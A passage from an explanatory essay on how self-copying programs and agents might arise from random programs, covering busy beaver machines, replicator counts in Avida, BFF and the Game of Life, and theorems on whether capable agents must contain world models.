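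Estimates like this are least reliable for machines that people pick because they are unusual, such as the five-state machine that runs longest before halting. Measuring in Reflection's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* explains that this machine also repeats a simple calculation, and halts when its number leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3. The expected number of tries is about three, but the machine takes 15. The chance of at least 15 tries is about 1 in 290, which isn't surprising for a machine picked from millions because it runs longest. Agents are also rare exceptions, so an estimate based on typical programs could easily miss them.

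Conway called a statement "probviously" true if it seems obvious on probabilistic grounds but has no proof. The six-state machine Antihydra probviously runs for ever. Other six-state machines probviously halt, and one has an estimated 2/5 chance of halting. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad model can assign probability 1 of halting to a machine that has been proved never to halt.

As of late October 2026, nobody had proved whether Antihydra halts. Dos Santos and colleagues at Google DeepMind list it as unresolved in a paper about an AI system that looks for shortcuts of the kind Racheline found. From a machine's run, the system generates a candidate rule that summarises many steps at once, then proves the rule in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It found exact arithmetical descriptions for eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed before, but whether they halt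 is still unknown. The Collatz conjecture is an unsolved problem about a rule similar to Antihydra's, but solving one problem would not automatically settle the other.

### Can an algorithm make these estimates?

People found the random-walk argument for Antihydra by studying that one machine. A theory that covers a large class of programs would need a systematic way of producing such arguments. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper, has been looking for one. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) discusses a "no-coincidence principle", an unproven hope that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. If the principle is true and agents turn out to be surprisingly common among short programs, then some heuristic argument explains why, and an estimator could use it.

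ARC has had its clearest success with neural networks, which are easier to handle than arbitrary programs because they always finish after a fixed number of steps. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output, over random inputs, of simple layered networks whose weights are chosen at random. The usual method, sampling, is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs. ARC's method calculates an estimate from the weights without running the network, and for wide networks it is more accurate than sampling. ARC conjectures that every type of network has a method of this kind that does at least as well as sampling, averaged over random networks of that type.

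A random network is the easy case because, like the first step of Life, it starts with independent parts. Training creates relations between the parts, and ARC expects the step from random to trained networks to be much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, includes one with only 432 adjustable numbers. ARC says that matching the accuracy of sampling on that network would be a major breakthrough. Even success might not produce a simple theory, because ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows the explanation the algorithm uses to be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to understand.

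## How self-copying programs arise without a designer

We can only guess at the probabilities of most stages between a short program and an agent, but we can measure how often replicators appear. Replicators are patterns or programs that copy themselves. In a few small programming languages, researchers have run every program of a certain length, or many millions of random ones, and counted the replicators. A theory of emergence that can't explain these counts is unlikely to explain how agents emerge.

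### Every eight-instruction program in Avida

Avida is a software platform for experiments on evolution. Its programs are strings of instructions from a set of 26, which researchers label a to z, and each program runs on its own simulated processor. Experiments usually start with a replicator that a person has written. Avida's designers assumed that a random process would never find one, according to LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*

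C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, ran all 26^8 (about 209 billion) programs of eight instructions and found 914 replicators, but found none among the 8 billion programs of seven instructions. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, had already ruled out lengths five and six. A program counts as a replicator in this work only if its offspring can also reproduce, because many programs split into two pieces that can't reproduce.

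All 914 replicators contain the same three instructions. One sets aside memory for the offspring, one copies a single instruction into that memory, and one splits off the finished copy. Each replicator also needs a way to jump back and repeat the copying step. About three-quarters do this with one group of instructions and about a quarter with another.

The frequency of replicators at this length is

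$$f=\frac{914}{26^8}\approx 4.4\times10^{-9}$$

or one program in 228 million. Taking the logarithm gives the information needed to replicate, −log₂ f, which is about 27.8 bits. Spelling out one particular eight-instruction program takes 37.6 bits. The difference of 9.8 bits reflects the freedom to choose any of the 914.

Finding the first replicator by drawing programs at random takes an average of 1/f draws, or 228 million, where f is the fraction of programs that replicate. A computer that tests a million programs a second would need just under four minutes. A billion draws should produce 4.4 replicators on average, and Adami and LaBar found six when they tried it.

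The same calculation greatly underestimates how common replicators are if we base it on one that a person wrote. Avida's standard example has 15 instructions. If all of them had to be exactly right, 1,000 processors each testing a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it. Adami and LaBar tested a billion random programs of that length and found 58 replicators. That is one in 17 million, about 10^14 times more than the calculation predicts. The replicators carry only about 24 bits of information, the equivalent of five fully specified instructions, and the other ten can be almost anything.

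The frequency of replicators also changes with program length. C G and Adami (2021), in *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world*, ran all 5.4 trillion programs of nine instructions and found 36,171 replicators, or one in 150 million. Among random programs, Adami and LaBar found about one in 9 million at length 30, but one in 18 million at length 100. A longer program has more places to put the code that does the copying, but it also has more room for an instruction that ruins the copying, which may explain the decline from length 30 to length 100.

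Adami and LaBar express these results as a general formula: the probability that a random program replicates is 2^−I, where I is the information needed to replicate, in bits. I is the same quantity as functional information, which some researchers have proposed as the basis of a general law. In Avida, however, I was calculated from the count of replicators, so the formula only restates that count. To predict a count, we need a value of I from another source. If we use the value from programs of length 15 for programs of length 8, the formula predicts 58 replicators per billion programs, about 13 times too many.

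The number of replicators also depends on the language, just as description length depends on the choice of universal machine. If one of Avida's 26 instructions meant "copy the whole program", replicators would be very common. Avida has no such instruction, but it does provide instructions for allocating memory, copying and dividing.

### Biased typewriters

Random typing produces English words more often if each letter is as likely as it is in English text. The word "origins" is one of about 8 billion strings of seven letters, so a billion strings typed with all letters equally likely have roughly a one-in-eight chance of including it. When Adami and LaBar drew letters at English frequencies, they found it twice in a billion strings.

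We can estimate the gain from the entropy H of the mix, which measures how evenly it uses the 26 letters. H is 1 if all letters are equally common and 0 if the typewriter only types one letter. A biased typewriter concentrates on about 26^(LH) typical strings of length L out of the 26^L possible ones. Each typical string therefore becomes more likely by a factor of

$$E=26^{L(1-H)}$$

For English, H is about 0.89, so E is about 12 for a seven-letter word. This raises the expected number of hits in a billion tries from 0.12 to 1.5.

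To apply this to Avida, Adami and LaBar counted how often each instruction occurred in the 58 replicators of length 15. They then drew a billion new programs with those frequencies and found 14,495 replicators, 250 times as many as before. The formula had predicted 81 times as many, because H was 0.91. Adami and LaBar suspect the prediction was too low partly because the formula treats instructions as independent, while some instructions work together in real replicators. For example, the pair "gb" is much more common in the length-8 replicators than it would be if "g" and "b" occurred independently.

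An uneven mix of instructions helps only if it favours the instructions that replicators need. A mix that leaves out the instruction for dividing has an entropy below 1, so by the formula it should yield more replicators, but it can't produce any. A mix taken from replicators of one length also works less well for programs of other lengths. For programs of eight instructions, the mix from length-8 replicators gave 230 replicators per 100 million programs, the mix from length-15 replicators gave 16, and an unbiased mix gave 0.6.

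Adami and LaBar had to find replicators before they knew which mix to use. This matters for the universal prior because a program that generates biased strings must contain the bias. Stating 26 frequencies with three bits each takes 78 bits, while a 250-fold gain in the odds of a replicator offsets only 8. The bias therefore helps only if it has a very short description or if the world already supplies it. Chemistry supplies a bias, since some molecular building blocks form much more readily than others, but Adami and LaBar point out that this bias can lower the odds of a replicator as well as raise them.

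### Random programs that rewrite each other

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) let random programs run on each other, whereas each program in the Avida search ran alone. Their main language, BFF, is a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language. Ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions: four move a pair of heads along the tape, two add or subtract 1, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and two form loops. Most other bytes do nothing.

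The "soup" consists of 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In every epoch, the system:

1. puts the programs into random pairs;
2. joins each pair into a tape of 128 bytes;
3. runs the tape for at most 8,192 steps;
4. cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup.

A program and its data share the same tape, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. The system adds a few random mutations, but it never scores or copies a program. Even so, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in about 40% of 1,000 runs.

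One of these replicators consists of a short loop and its mirror image. On each pass, the loop copies one byte, then moves the read head right and the write head left, so the partner receives the program backwards. Since the program reads the same in both directions, the reversed copy works just as well.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers with a measure they call high-order entropy, which is the information per byte implied by how often each byte value occurs, minus the size per byte after compression. Random bytes score about zero, because each carries 8 bits and compression saves nothing. If the soup consists of copies of one program with 64 different bytes, the byte frequencies give 6 bits per byte, but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the score is close to 6. As a check, in one run they gave each of the 8 million starting bytes a unique label that was copied along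 with the byte. About 3 million labels survived in a soup without a takeover. During a takeover, the number fell suddenly as the entropy score rose.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. To test whether replicators were already present in the random starting soup, they stopped 1,000 runs after 128 epochs. Replicators had taken over in only three of them, compared with 22% of runs when one hand-written replicator was added at the start. Replicators also took over when mutation was switched off, and did so in about half the runs when the sequence of pairings was fixed as well.

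The short runs support a weaker claim than this. If a takeover is equally likely to begin in every epoch, a rate that produces takeovers in 40% of runs within 16,000 epochs would produce about four in 1,000 runs of 128 epochs, close to the three observed. This rules out most of the replicators having been there from the start. But we would see the same result if new random programs were appearing in the soup at a steady rate. The runs without mutation show that interaction is enough to produce replicators, but not that it is better than random search at finding them.

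Replicators also appeared in other languages. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, they took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run. Programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor, produced several generations of replicators, each displacing the last. *Computational Evolution*, a blog post about an independent replication, reports that BFF replicators still emerge when every program gets one turn in each position of the pair. They did not emerge when execution started at a random point on the tape, or when both programs ran at once in alternating steps. However, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw replicators emerge with random starting points in a version of Forth with one long tape. Those replicators typically began with a long stretch of code that did nothing, which probably protected them when execution started in the middle.

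The exception was SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is not positive. No replicators appeared in billions of executions. The shortest one that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write takes 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. When they put one into the soup, its copies often took over quickly, so the obstacle is producing the first one. If all 25 bytes had to be exact, a random program would need to get 200 bits right. Avida's hand-written replicator shows that such estimates can be far too high, but even getting 50 bits right would take about 10^15 tries.

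### The first replicator and the takeover

High-order entropy shows when replicators have taken over, which may be long after the first one appeared. *BFF* (2026), by Knierim, Versari and colleagues, some of whom also co-wrote *Computational Life*, tests for replication directly. The test runs a candidate program next to random bytes, takes whatever it writes into the partner's half, runs that next to fresh random bytes, and repeats this for five rounds. It does this several times in parallel and counts the positions at which the results agree. A program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes survive.

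Knierim and colleagues tested programs directly for self-replication and found the first replicator in a BFF soup after about 5 million programs on average. In a soup of 131,072 programs, that takes fewer than 40 epochs, whereas takeovers in the 2024 experiments typically took thousands of epochs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer experiments mainly used a dialect that moves the read head automatically after each copy. But the direct test also finds replicators that die out before they spread, which the older method could not detect.

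Knierim and colleagues then replaced the soup with random sampling. When all byte values were equally likely, they had to test 29 million programs per replicator, about six times as many as in the soup. When they used the mix of bytes that the soup writes shortly before a takeover, the number fell to 1.7 million. A simpler mix, in which each byte had an even chance of being an instruction or doing nothing and was then picked at random from that kind, needed only 450,000. Counting byte 64 among the instructions reduced this to 94,000, because that value helps a program place its heads exactly one program length apart. This mix can be described in a sentence, unlike Avida's table of 26 frequencies.

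Knierim and colleagues concluded that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to search. Their results support a narrower claim, that interaction is a fairly good search method unless someone supplies random search with a good mix of bytes, in which case it is a poor one by comparison. Sampling replaces whole programs, while an interaction in the soup changes only 1% to 2% of the bytes until a takeover begins. When they mutated bytes at those rates, with all values equally likely, they had to test 200 to 440 million programs per replicator, compared with 5 million in the soup. With the soup's own mix of bytes, they still needed 10 to 19 million. Random mutation needed fewer tests than the soup only with the mixes they had designed.

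The takeover requires interaction, because a program that never runs on another one can't spread. Knierim and colleagues also blocked copies that brought together bytes from different sources, to prevent complex programs from being assembled out of simpler parts. Replicators still appeared, somewhat later, but could no longer take over. Even when the researchers blocked all copying, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting 1, about 40% of very long runs produced a replicator.

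A replicator does not always take over once it appears. In Coreworld, an earlier system that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe, researchers added a working replicator, but errors in its own copying drove it extinct. *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* (Fischbacher, 2025) gives a chemical example without copying errors. Two molecules are mirror images, and each speeds up the formation of more of its own kind from a shared building block. If the molecules can also fall apart, the more common kind loses more of them, and the two end up equally common, however unequal they were at the start. The molecules act as catalysts, which change how fast a reaction reaches equilibrium but not where the equilibrium lies. In BFF, by contrast, a replicator permanently overwrites its partner, so the soup does not tend to return to a balance.

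The first replicators to take over may not last either. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) ran about 524,000 Z80 programs of 32 bytes each. The first replicators to spread were chains of instruction pairs that filled the whole program, with each pair copying two bytes. Replicators that used a block-copy instruction needed only a few bytes and tolerated mutations better, so they later displaced the chains.

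This happened faster when programs that could evaluate a polynomial got more chances to interact, because the compact replicators had room for the extra code. When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copy instruction and closely related instructions, replicators that copied one byte at a time in a loop took over instead, but they did so consistently only when evaluating the polynomial brought an advantage. Without that advantage, the takeover was still incomplete after 10 million epochs.

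### Replicators in the Game of Life

A program in a soup stays intact until another program overwrites it, and its language has a copy instruction. Replicators in Conway's Game of Life have neither advantage. They have to build their copies by colliding gliders and other small patterns while every cell keeps updating.

We know that replicators are possible in Life, but Life's ability to run any program isn't enough to show this. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) construct a one-dimensional cellular automaton that can run any program and prove that it can't contain a non-trivial replicator. Its cells form a tape on which the heads of Turing machines move and compute. Each head marks the cells it visits, and a head stops for ever if it comes too close to another head or enters a cell that another has marked. A head can carry out any computation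 within its own territory, but it can't build or recruit another head. It can therefore print a description of itself, as ordinary programs can, but it can't make a second machine to read that description.

Cotler and colleagues show that a stronger condition guarantees replicators. The condition is that the automaton can simulate every other automaton of the same dimension, region by region. Conway's Game of Life meets it.

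The replicators people have built in Life are enormous. Gemini (2010), which has more than 800,000 live cells, was the first spaceship to move by building a copy of itself, according to *Gemini Expedition*. *Linear propagator*, a wiki page, describes a pattern Dave Greene published in 2013 as arguably Life's first explicit replicator. It has 290,096 live cells, spans a square almost 15 million cells on a side, and takes 237 million steps per cycle. Each parent makes one child, which then blocks it from making more, as the blog post *New Technology from the Replicator Project* (2013) explains, so whether the pattern counts as a replicator depends on the definition. *Fully self-directed replication* (2018) notes that people dispute whether such patterns are true replicators.

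On a random grid, only about one position in 10^87,000 would have live cells everywhere Greene's pattern has them, even if we ignore its dead cells. A random grid 10^60 cells on a side should contain any given pattern of up to 398 cells, but not one nearly as large as Greene's. As in Avida, however, we can infer little about the simplest replicator from one that people designed. HighLife, the variant of Life with a 12-cell replicator, differs only in that a dead cell with six live neighbours also becomes live. Its replicator fits into a five-by-five square and, with a ring of dead cells around it, appears at about one position in 560 trillion on a random grid. Nobody knows how small a replicator can be in Life itself.

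Random grids in Life settle into debris, mostly small patterns that stay still or repeat, with an occasional glider passing through. In *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter guessed that replicators in such a field would often be destroyed, because patterns in Life are hard to defend and a barrier also hinders expansion. We would therefore need to know both the size of the smallest replicator and how often one survives among the debris, and nobody has measured the survival rate.

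Cotler and colleagues conjecture that large random grids produce replicators. Their grid is a square of area A whose opposite edges join up. They propose that for every A above some threshold, at least a fraction δ > 0 of all starting grids will show non-trivial self-replication at some point. As worded, this is a weak claim because δ can depend on A. A single starting grid is a fraction 2^−A of the total, so finding one that works for each large A would be enough to prove it. The conjecture becomes much more interesting if δ has to stay the same as the grid grows, because replicators would then be a normal outcome on large grids.

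In *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026), Yin looks for replicators in all 262,144 rules of the same type as Life. A rule passes the first test if the number of separate patterns on a random grid keeps growing, or if the same pattern turns up at least three times. About 7.7% of the rules passed, including Life, but the blocks and other debris that Life leaves behind would be enough for it to pass. When Yin doubled the run length for a sample of rules, about two-thirds of those that had failed now passed. The 7.7% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how common replicators are.

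A stricter test places a pattern alone on an empty grid, checks that it still multiplies, and then deletes single cells to see whether it stops multiplying. Yin estimates that 1.56% of the rules pass. This test has the opposite problem, because it excludes replicators that can still multiply after losing a cell.

Yin also looked for features that predict which rules pass the first test, and the best predictor was how much the number of live cells changes from step to step. Combined with four other measures, it could distinguish a rule that passed from one that failed 85% of the time, when given one of each. Yin calls small changes approximate conservation of mass, by analogy with physics, but the approximation is rough. In rules that passed, the number of live cells still changed by an average of 21% of the whole grid at every step, compared with 34% in the others. The result fits the idea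 that copies need surroundings that don't destroy them at once, but it doesn't identify which rules in the 7.7% have real replicators.

### From counts to a formula

The table compares how often replicators occur in Avida and BFF. The last column gives the base-2 logarithm of the number of programs per replicator, which is the information needed to replicate when programs come from that mix.

| Language and program length | Mix of instructions | Programs per replicator | Bits |
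|---|---|---|---|
| Avida, 8 instructions (C G and colleagues) | Even | 228 million | 27.8 |
| Avida, 9 instructions (C G and Adami) | Even | 150 million | 27.2 |
| Avida, 15 instructions (Adami and LaBar) | Even | 17 million | 24.0 |
| Avida, 15 instructions (Adami and LaBar) | From known replicators | 69,000 | 16.1 |
| BFF, 64 bytes (Knierim and colleagues) | Even | 29 million | 24.8 |
| BFF, 64 bytes (Knierim and colleagues) | Half instructions | 450,000 | 18.8 |
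| BFF, 64 bytes (Knierim and colleagues) | Half instructions or the byte 64 | 94,000 | 16.5 |

If a world tries n random programs, and a replicator that appears has a probability s of taking over, the expected number of successful replicators is

$$K\approx n\,2^{-I}\,s$$

where I is the number of bits in the last column. This explains a good deal. In SUBLEQ, s is fairly high, but I is probably so large that K stays close to zero. In the Game of Life, n can be as large as we like, but nobody knows I or s. The formula also shows why the mix of instructions matters so much. Saving eight bits has the same effect as making the soup 256 times larger.

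The formula assumes that a replicator appears all at once, which is not always true. In Forth, the one-byte replicator spread first, and replicators that copied the whole program developed from it. The chains of instruction pairs in the Z80 soup may have grown similarly, since a single pair already copies two bytes. If a partial replicator can spread, many variants of it arise, and a full replicator appears much sooner than its information content suggests. Predicting this requires knowing which partial replicators work, which researchers have so far learned only by running the programs.

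We also can't tell from K what the successful replicators can evolve into. Avida's 914 replicators fall into two classes, according to how they jump back to repeat the copying. C G and colleagues let each one evolve separately in ten populations, in a world that rewarded programs for carrying out logical operations. The larger class often evolved this ability, and the smaller class rarely or never did. When all 914 competed in the same population, descendants of just three, all from the larger class, won 131 of 200 runs. Competition therefore favours the more evolvable class if replicators are common. If they are so rare that a world gets only one, and each of the 914 is equally likely, the chance that it belongs to the less evolvable class is about one in four.

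## When selection produces agents instead of fixed responses

The replicators that arise in soups of random programs follow a fixed copying routine. They do not model their surroundings or compare possible actions, and do not need to, because the same routine works on almost any neighbour. Yet on Earth, selection among replicators eventually produced animals that plan. To estimate how often that happens, we need to know when a model of the world helps a replicator more than a fixed response does. Some researchers have tried to prove what a system must contain if it behaves successfully. Others have run selection in simulated worlds and examined what evolved.

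### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early theorem is from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator observes the state S of some system and chooses a response R. S and R together determine an outcome Z. The regulator is good if it makes Z as predictable as possible, meaning that Z has the lowest possible entropy.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always give the same response to the same state of a system. If a regulator chose at random between two responses that led to different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by always using one of them. If both led to the same outcome, choosing at random would add complexity without improving the result. The response is therefore a function of the state, R = f(S), which they call a model of the system.

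That is a strange use of the word "model", because f can be constant. In a room that stays at 20 degrees whatever the weather, a regulator that never does anything is optimal, and by this definition it is a model of the room. The regulator also receives the state S directly, so it has nothing to infer. John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agency, wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the paper's title and summary may be the most misleading of any mathematics paper he had seen. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that the definition covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem is no evidence that agents need one.

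*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that whenever an agent performs a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model. But an observer can also find goals and beliefs to fit almost any behaviour, so such an interpretation doesn't distinguish a planner from a fixed response.

Wentworth's own repair changes the task. The regulator sees some data about the system and must choose what to store in a limited memory before it learns which game it is playing. It must then act on the stored information alone. If the possible games are varied enough, an optimal regulator with the smallest possible memory has to store the probabilities of the system's states given the data, and nothing else. For example, an animal exploring a valley can remember a single route if it will only ever need water. If it might need water, food or shelter,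 and won't know which until nightfall, it has to remember something more like a map.

### Selection theorems

Wentworth calls results of this kind selection theorems. Natural selection, neural network training and competition between firms all filter systems by how well they do, so a theorem about what successful systems have in common could apply to all three. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, Wentworth traces his interest to the bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists describe it as gathering information, keeping an internal model and making decisions, but the models they work with are simple dynamical systems.

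Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on the foundations of agency, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, a short history of the question, calls the claim that it does a "pre-formal conjecture", because nobody has yet defined its terms precisely. Roughly, agent-like behaviour means pushing the world towards a narrow target, and agent-like architecture means containing a model of the world and a process that searches for good actions.

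Wentworth's version, in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), concerns systems that steer distant parts of the world into a small set of states. One participant in the discussion suggested a virus as a possible counterexample. A virus released into a large population steers many people into coughing, but it does no planning. The participant added that the virus's success might be traced to whatever process built it. In nature, that process is selection, which can work by trial and error without a model of anything. So a lineage of viruses can be very good at spreading without any planning by the virus or by selection.

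### The world-model theorem

The strongest selection theorem so far applies to agents that can pursue many goals, not just succeed at one task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can question such an agent about those goals can work out how its world behaves.

The world has a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state s and takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a fixed probability p that depends only on s, a and s′. The agent has at least two actions and can reach every state from every other.

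A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent is a rule that turns a goal and the history so far into an action, without randomness. It has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem says that the agent's choices then determine an estimate p̂ of every transition probability p, with

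$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a perfect agent, the right-hand side is the typical error from estimating the probability by watching (n − 1)/2 attempts. If the true probability is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and within 0.007 at depth 10,001. But for a transition with probability 0.001, the error at depth 101 can be nearly five times the probability itself, so a capable agent may know almost nothing about rare transitions.

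The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often action a in state s leads to s′. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press the left button, then try the action 10 times and reach s′ at most r times;
- press the right button, then try the action 10 times and reach s′ more than r times.

The agent can always return to s and try again, with no time limit, so its chance of success depends only on the button and the transition probability. If that probability is 0.7, the chance of at most 6 successes is 35% and the chance of at most 7 is 62%. A perfect agent therefore presses right when r is 6 and left when r is 7. We raise r from 0 and note where the agent switches. A switch at 7 means the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more tries per bet would narrow the range.

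An imperfect agent can be only slightly wrong about where to switch. With a failure rate of 50%, the agent in this example could switch anywhere from 6 to 8. It could not press left when r is 5, because its chance of success would be 15%, less than half of the 85% it would have by pressing right.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the next step can be optimal for every one-step goal even though its choices can't be used to narrow down any transition probability. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

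### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes a capable agent, so it does not show when selection would produce one or how long that would take. It proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, meaning that someone else could reconstruct the model from the agent's answers. Richens and colleagues point out that it does not prove the agent uses the model to plan.

The result depends heavily on the choice of goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that these goals feel unnatural, and that being good at them amounts to knowing the transition probabilities. One such goal is to bet correctly on whether a path will be blocked more than six times in ten, which few organisms have ever had to do.

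Harwood and colleagues instead ask what we can learn from an agent that is perfect at a single task. If the world has n states and m actions, and all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, an optimal policy carries exactly

$$n\log_2 m$$

bits of information about the world. There are mⁿ ways to assign an action to each state. By swapping the effects of actions, we can turn any world in which one assignment is best into a world in which another is best, so each assignment is best in an equal share of worlds. Learning which one is best therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ.

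With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while a full description of the world takes 1,900 probabilities. An ideal thermostat with two states and two actions carries 2 bits. Being perfect at one task therefore requires some information about the world, but far less than a world model contains. A fixed response to each state is enough to hold that information. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the agent's internal structure.

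Richens and colleagues tested how much of the original theorem holds under weaker assumptions. They trained an agent in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to it. But the model of the world inferred from its choices was still accurate on average, and the error shrank as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *World Models in Pieces* why such failures are to be expected. They prove that if an agent acts only on the goal and the current state, and is not perfect, no limit below 100% on its failure rate holds at every depth. Small mistakes add up, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each sub-goal does only half as well as possible on a chain of 69. Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, so that ignorance of an irrelevant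 part of the world does not count against it. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so we can use it to confirm an agent's knowledge only of a world we already understand.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds that the agent can't fully see. In the second case, an agent that sees nothing can be optimal for the bets because there is no time limit. It presses the right button, then wanders at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes acknowledges that the only reasoning this agent needs is the arithmetic for the first move, and that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. Slow success usually does count for less for living things and for replicators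 in a soup.

### Memory

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a theorem that is easier to apply to evolution, because it requires only good average performance and concerns what an agent must remember. Suppose an animal sees one of two equally likely signals, which then disappears. After the first signal, food is behind the left door 75% of the time, and after the second, it is behind the right door 75% of the time. An animal that remembers the signal can find food 75% of the time. An animal whose internal state is the same after both signals finds food 50% of the time, however it chooses, which is a third less often.

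Nayebi's general result is that an agent's average loss is at least

$$q\cdot\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

where q is the share of tests on which the agent has confused two histories that call for opposite bets, and each bet is better than even by at least γ. In the example, q is 1 and γ is 0.25, which gives one third. If the tests involve only one pair of signals in a hundred, the loss falls to a third of one per cent, and selection would have little reason to favour memory.

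The structure that the theorem shows an agent must have therefore depends on the tests. Nayebi derives further consequences for particular kinds of tests, for example that the agent must keep track of which of several regimes the world is in. But no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make a distinction that never affects its success.

### Lookup tables and limits on size

Even a perfect record on every test over a finite period does not by itself imply agent-like structure, so it does not settle Garrabrant's question. Suppose an agent acts for T steps and receives one of k possible observations at each step. Its behaviour consists of one action for each possible history, and there are k + k² + … + k<sup>T</sup> histories. Because that number is finite, a table could list the agent's action for every history. The table would behave exactly as the agent does for all T steps without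 containing a planner.

The table's obvious weakness is its size. With only two possible observations and 100 steps, it needs about 2.5 × 10^30 entries. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* is about the conditions under which agent-like behaviour does imply agent-like structure, a problem that a team led by Alex Altair worked on in early 2024. Altair and others have found a limit on size the most promising condition, because it rules out the table without any reference to planning.

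The bets in the world-model theorem show how such a limit could work. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 possible transitions. If each bet involves 50 attempts, there are 50 useful bets about each transition, so a table of the right buttons has 100,000 one-bit entries. But a perfect agent switches buttons only once per transition. We can therefore replace the 50 entries for each transition with the number at which the agent switches, which takes fewer than 6 bits. This reduces the table to about 11,300 bits. Those 2,000 numbers, divided by 50, are estimates of the transition probabilities. An agent with too little room for the full table could therefore still choose the right buttons by storing the world model.

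A program can store a model without using it to plan, and a size limit may fail to produce a planner for at least two reasons. First, a program far smaller than the table of responses can consist entirely of rules of thumb, like a bacterium's rule to keep swimming while the sugar concentration rises. Second, in a small world the table may be smaller than any planner, as with the ideal thermostat, whose table takes 2 bits. The limit therefore favours planning only when there are too many situations to list. Whether a search finds the planner also depends on how it weighs program length against running time.

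Another difficulty is that nobody knows exactly what to look for inside the agent. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Alex Flint considered an agent that builds its world model by gradient descent and then plans by gradient descent. Flint argued that one could merge the two processes into an agent that does the same job but has no separate parts identifiable as the model and the planner. If so, a theorem that an agent must contain a separate world model would be false, and a weaker theorem would need a definition of structure that still applies to the merged agent.

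### Agents that evolved without rewards

The theorems don't cover whether selection can find a good policy. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, examines this by letting simulated agents evolve with no rewards or assigned task. The agents live on square grids 64 to 1,024 cells wide, and the largest grid held more than 60,000 of them.

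Each agent has a small neural network with 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers, which start out random. An agent needs water, energy and a material called biomass. It dies if it runs out of water or energy or if another agent kills it, and otherwise it eventually dies of old age. When it has collected enough, it can produce a child, whose network is a copy with small random changes. The experiment starts with working bodies, senses and a "reproduce" action, so selection only has to produce networks that use them.

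The main experiment takes place on a beach with water on one side. Early on, agents multiply in the water, and some stray onto land, fail to find their way back, and die, leaving their biomass there. In one typical run, the agents could sense only their own condition and the contents of the cell they stood on. Almost all the biomass ended up on land, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

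When Bejjani and colleagues gave the agents a compass, some began to walk inland, eat the biomass and return to the water. In a typical run, these "miners" appeared after about 150,000 steps and had cleared the beach by 200,000. The population then survived to the end of the run, at 2 million steps. The table gives the results of four runs for each combination of world size and senses. A run counts as showing mining if the biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak.

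| World size | Starting agents | Mining, with compass | Mining, without | Extinct, with compass | Extinct, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
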